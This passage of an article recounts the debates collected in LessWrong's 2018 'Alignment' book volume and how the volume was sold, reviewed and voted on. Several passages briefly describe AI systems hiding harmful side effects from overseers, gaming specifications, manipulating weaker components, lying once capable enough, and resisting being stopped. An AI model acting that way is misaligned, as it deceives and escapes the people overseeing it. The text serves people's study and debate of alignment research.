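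Yudkowsky argued first that a system made of well-meaning parts can have bad aims. He considered assistants who each work for a single day, can learn some algebra and see only a fragment of the task. He doubted that any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program. In that case their good intentions would be useless, because none of them would know what the program was doing. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces replies in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

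Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. But he thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so the task is to start with weak agents that don't use them and combine those agents without introducing any. He thought the disagreement was about how far complex thinking can be split into small pieces, and he wanted to test this on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Testing seems the right response, since neither of them could settle the matter by argument.

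Yudkowsky liked the idea of having an AI imitate people. A system trained to achieve a result that its developers can check may also do something harmful that they cannot detect. His example is a program that solves Rubik's cubes while using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a good person would have no such hidden behavior. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that beats a particular Go master than one whose moves an expert cannot distinguish from the master's. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to copy a human exactly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, while a less exact copy might lose the safety that made imitation attractive.

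Christiano accepted nearly all of this and said he was not relying on perfect imitation. He planned to have a more capable overseer look inside the weaker system for hidden side effects, and to develop separate methods for finding situations where the system would behave badly. He considered both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed. This is a considerable concession, because the four steps above solve neither problem.

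In his *Response* to Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky reduced the dispute to two points. He expected gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, to produce systems with strange flaws that would take far longer than a few months to remove. He also doubted that corrigibility had a simple core that would survive as systems became more capable. As evidence for the first point, he mentioned generative adversarial networks, a method of training image generators, which had not worked smoothly when researchers first tried them. Their early trouble shows that a new training method can be unreliable, but it falls far short of showing that a system's motives will be wrong.

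### Scale and goals

Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* gives three tests for proposals like Christiano's. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it still works when the AI becomes much more capable than its designers expected. For example, an approximate description of what people want may be good enough for a weak system but disastrous for one that searches hard for loopholes. A proposal is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being extremely capable. A system that is safe because it understands human wishes perfectly may be unsafe if it understands them only fairly well. A proposal is robust to relative scale if it still works when one part becomes much stronger than another, such as when a trained system becomes much stronger than the part meant to check it.

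Garrabrant allows that a proposal can lack one of these kinds of robustness and still be worth pursuing, as long as its author knows this and can explain why it will not matter. The same categories help sort Yudkowsky's objections to iterated amplification. His objection about one-day assistants concerns scaling down, and his fear that a clever aggregate would manipulate its simple members concerns relative scale.

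The last piece challenges an argument for expecting dangerous AI, which concludes that any superintelligence will relentlessly pursue a goal and resist attempts to stop it. The argument begins with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and lead it back to where it started, poorer each time. A highly intelligent agent should avoid such losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey a few rules of consistency, it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.

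Shah shows that this does not follow. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function over complete histories of the world, where U(h) = 1 if the robot twitches at every moment in history h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. Yet nobody would say that the robot was pursuing a goal in any worrying sense. A similar function can be constructed for any behaviour, so consistency alone rules out no behaviour. Predicting danger requires a further assumption about the utility function, for instance that it is simple or that it depends on how much of some resource the agent controls. Shah accepts that there may be other reasons to expect goal-directed AI, including that people may build it deliberately.

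In a prize-winning review, Kosoy agreed with the mathematics but thought Shah had misread his opponents. As Kosoy understood Yudkowsky, the consistency theorems were meant to show that expected utility is the right way to model an agent that has goals, not to prove that an AI would have them. Kosoy conceded that this model implies very little without further assumptions, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions. Shah hoped that people could avoid building goal-directed systems, but Kosoy doubted it, because protecting the world from somebody else's misaligned AI would probably take long-term planning that only a goal-directed system can do.

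## How buyers, reviewers and researchers judged it

The team sold *Alignment* only as part of the five-volume set, so the sales figures give an idea of how many people wanted LessWrong's essays on paper, but not how many wanted the ones about AI.

### Sales

According to the thread under Ben Pace's announcement, the team sold 270 sets on the first day out of a planned print run of 1,000. A team member put the chance of running out at about 10%. Sales then passed 700, the team doubled the print run to 2,000, and sales soon reached 1,000. By the time of *Final Day to Order LW Books by Christmas for US*, a reminder to customers in North America, sales had reached 1,600 and the team had increased the print run again, "by an order of magnitude". A comment under the reminder reports that sales had reached 2,000.

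Accounts of the original plan differ. The economist Tyler Cowen's *What is the meta-rational thing to do here?* quotes an email from the makers saying they had planned only 500 sets and had sold that many in 48 hours. The team's own thread gives 1,000 on the first day. The email may refer to an earlier plan, but nobody explained the difference.

One surprised reader asked whether a single person had bought 1,500 copies. The team replied that over 96% of customers had bought one set each. That makes nearly 2,000 buyers, more than 30 times as many as the 59 users who had voted on the contents.

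An order of magnitude, taken literally, means at least 10,000 sets. But the books were out of stock on Amazon by September 2021, so either sales far exceeded 2,000 or the phrase was used loosely. Under *Book Launch*, the announcement of the next set later that year, a reader asked about a reprint. The team had no plans for one and said that not planning one was probably a mistake. The first set was back in print by August 2023.

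### The year on the cover

Howie Lempel's complaint that a LessWrong book called "Alignment" looks like a selection from every year was part of a longer argument with Habryka. Ozzie Gooen started the argument by saying that in five years he would struggle to remember which elegant title went with which year. He also hoped that much of the 2018 material would look antiquated in ten years, in which case readers would want to know its date.

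Habryka defended leaving the year off the front cover by asking who would care in five years whether an essay came from 2017 or 2018. He wanted people to choose a set by its contents. When the team tested a title that included the year, people thought they would have to buy the 2018 books before the 2019 ones. He had also tried to fit the year on the front, but found that each cover in a five-book set could be only a fifth as complex as a normal one. Another commenter pointed out that annual anthologies of science writing and horror fiction put the year or number in their titles without confusing anybody, and received the reply "I totally agree with you, but I lost that argument."

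LessWrong now labels the set "Best of 2018" on its page of winning posts, as the critics wanted. Gooen's argument was stronger for *Alignment* than for the other volumes, because AI research goes out of date faster than advice on how to argue.

### Gasarch's review

Pace offered free copies to bloggers, including critics of the community, and promised to link to every review whatever its verdict. Few reviewers seem to have discussed the Alignment volume. LessWrong's list of posts about its annual reviews includes a commentary by the user hamnox, but it covers only *Epistemology*. The fullest outside assessment is by Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He announced a draft in *Review of A Blog Book based on the Less Wrong Blog* (2021), where he said the book was his first real exposure to the site. Gasarch was blunt in his review, even though Habryka had given him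 the opportunity to write it and Pace proofread it.

Gasarch marked each essay excellent, good or "meh":

| Volume | Excellent | Good | Meh |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Epistemology* | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| *Agency* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *Coordination* | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| *Curiosity* | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| *Alignment* | 2 | 3 | 5 |

*Alignment* had the largest share of essays he found meh, though *Epistemology* had fewer excellent ones. He still recommended the whole set.

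He called Krakovna's list of specification gaming excellent because it shows what the alignment problem is, and he thought Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue was great satire. He found the essays on the speed of AI progress of "mild interest". He wrote that the collection then "bogs down" in the debate over iterated amplification, which fills about a third of the volume. He kept wanting to shout at the book, "JUST TRY IT OUT AND SEE IF IT WORKS!"

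His draft described iterated amplification as a method in which an AI regularly has to explain its actions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI on LessWrong, replied that this was not the core idea, and that AI was still too weak for anyone to try the method. People could ask GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to explain its actions, but it did not seem to know the reasons for them. A model that did know might tell the truth only because it was not yet clever enough to lie convincingly. Kokotajlo compared researchers to medieval villagers with a dragon's egg. Until it hatches, they can practise on chickens and lizards, study domestication in general, or try to imagine what dragons are like.

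The discussion also included a partial counterexample, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which follows the same pattern as iterated amplification. A search improves on the moves its neural network suggests, and the network then learns to imitate the search. So people had tried the loop as a way to make a system more capable. But a board game has exact rules for winning, so success there is weak evidence about whether the loop would preserve good motives.

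Gasarch corrected his description and accepted that the method was not ready to try. He then asked how long people should debate an approach before anyone can test it. His first answer was "less than they do in this book". In the final version, he said such a debate is worthwhile if it produces interesting results along the way, as quantum computing research has, but that he "did not see that here".

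Gasarch's misunderstanding is probably the most useful thing in his review. He is a professor of computer science, and he read the third of the volume that covers one proposal and still misunderstood it, which suggests that Zhu's FAQ could not work as an introduction. His low marks are better evidence about how the volume works for outsiders than about the research. He came close to this view himself. In *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, about the next set, he made the same complaint about its AI essays but wondered whether the fault was theirs or his own impatience. He also thought he might have been "a bit harsh" on the first set.

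### Could LessWrong's voters judge alignment research?

Before the vote, Pace admitted in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* that many users could not tell which alignment posts were good. He was not too worried, because he hoped to turn the Alignment Forum's three introductory series into separate books, so good work left out of this one could still be printed. He also saw a deep connection between alignment and rationality, and expected the best alignment posts to contain ideas that many ordinary users would find helpful.

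Pace's remaining reason was that people can rely on others' judgement. He relied partly on researchers he trusted, such as Christiano, Demski and Wei Dai, to know which alignment work was useful, and voters could do the same. He was also willing to trust voters' own sense that they couldn't judge a post. But Christiano and Demski both wrote pieces in the volume. Voters who defer to respected researchers will tend to favour those researchers' own posts, which is close to the ranking by prestige that worried Arnold.

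After the vote, a user asked whether members of the Alignment Forum would have chosen the same AI posts. The team counted those members' votes separately and posted the result under *2018 Review*. In this count, Christiano's *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?* reached the overall top ten. It had missed the top ten AI posts in the full vote and cannot have finished much above 21st overall, so it rose by about eleven places or more. This is only modest evidence that general readers undervalued technical work, because Pace considered the full ranking accurate to within about ten places, and a count of fewer voters is noisier. The post got into the set anyway, though Gasarch found it too technical for his taste.

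Shah had a more basic objection, which cannot be settled by the members' tally. Arnold, assessing the project in February 2020, suggested a separate review for alignment, which might include work published outside the Alignment Forum. Shah did not want this. He thought there were two very different approaches to AI safety, which he admitted he was describing uncharitably as "MIRI-rationalist vs. everyone else", and that the forum mostly represented the first.

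Shah supported this with a rough headcount. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at Berkeley, had about ten graduate students as well as professors, engineers and undergraduates, but only he and Daniel Filan could reasonably count as part of the forum. OpenAI probably had more than ten people working on safety, but only Christiano counted. At DeepMind, only Ngo did. Shah was estimating who took part, so the forum could have had more formal members.

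Shah expected each side's ratings of the other's work to have little to do with its usefulness, but he thought newcomers would believe them and might use them to decide where to work. He compared the plan to having biologists decide which physics papers should be published, though he said this exaggerated the problem. Arnold thought it was more like some biologists starting an odd physics journal, which would do little harm. Shah disagreed because there was no public evaluation of this work yet, and he thought the first one would gain authority just by existing.

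Kosoy found the objection strange and thought people in the MIRI tradition should be able to recommend a DeepMind paper to one another if they saw something valuable in it. Anything said in public can mislead a non-expert, Kosoy argued, and the remedy for a bad idea is a good counterargument. Shah did not object to recommendations, though he doubted there would be many. He was more worried about rankings and critical reviews. He said he could give the counterarguments, but that they took a long time and people rarely abandon the first worldview they adopt. He added that a newcomer who sees fifty experts on one side and one on the other will reasonably believe the fifty, even if they are just the ones who use the site.

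Shah and Kosoy were arguing about a future review, but Shah's point applies at least as strongly to the vote behind the Alignment volume. That vote was open to 430 LessWrong users, and outside researchers without enough karma could not take part. Kosoy's answer works if readers know whose preferences the selection reflects, and the "Alignment" label and LessWrong's name on the book give them a fair indication.

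Arnold agreed that the stakes were higher for alignment. An alignment review had to be fair, and people also had to believe that it was. He suggested avoiding an obvious ranking, perhaps by using a survey and listing the chosen posts in random order, and leaving prizes until a decade or more later. He saw four ways to organise it:

- The Alignment Forum could review only its own posts. This was the safest choice, but it would miss progress made elsewhere.
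- A new body, separate from the forum, could represent all the main groups of researchers.
- The forum could host a review of the whole field and persuade those groups to take part. Arnold liked this best.
- The forum could review the whole field by its own standards and be open about having them.

Shah would have supported a truly representative body, but he thought it would be hard to create because most outside researchers would decide that the review was not worth their time. The only argument he thought might persuade them was that people would otherwise judge their work by MIRI's standards and misunderstand it, and he did not like relying on that argument.

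The idea came up again during the review of posts from 2021. By then Shah doubted that reviewers would catch the mistakes authors had missed, and he expected them to repeat old arguments about whether a line of work was worth doing. Someone pointed out that reviewers didn't need to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. Shah agreed but did not change his prediction. He estimated that he had already spent about six months on such debates.

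### Later collections

The next set, *The Engines of Cognition*, collected posts from 2019 in four volumes: *Trust*, *Modularity*, *Incentives* and *Failure*. It had no Alignment volume, and the editors spread the AI essays across all four. *Failure* included Christiano's *What failure looks like*, for example, and *Modularity* included Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which is about the kind of argument Shah had questioned.

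Alignment returned to the covers in 2023 with the third set, *The Carving of Reality*, which was announced in *Book Launch* and has 43 essays from 2020. Its four volumes include *Alignment & Agency* and *Timelines & Takeoff*. The latter has three essays by Kokotajlo, one of which argues against using GDP to measure takeoff, the measure Christiano had used in 2018. It also has an essay by Grace on sudden progress in history, a subject the editors had cut from the first set for lack of space.

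The team then switched from printed books to an online collection. Writing for the team in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*, kave (2024) explained that only a small fraction of the essays' readers ever saw the books, which took a long time to make and needed constant attention to shipping, sales and reprints. The online collection sorted the top 50 posts from each review into six categories. Two of these, "AI Strategy" and "Technical AI Safety", were about AI. The 2018 volume had put both kinds of writing in one book.

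LessWrong still holds a review every year. According to *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, and 363 people voted, about six times as many as in the first review. Only 135 of them cast six or more votes. The team now multiplies each vote by the user's strong-vote power, so people with more karma have more influence. Voters still get 500 points. In a comment on *Are we full of bullshit?*, the post that opened the 2024 Review, one user objected that only very active readers could spend them all.
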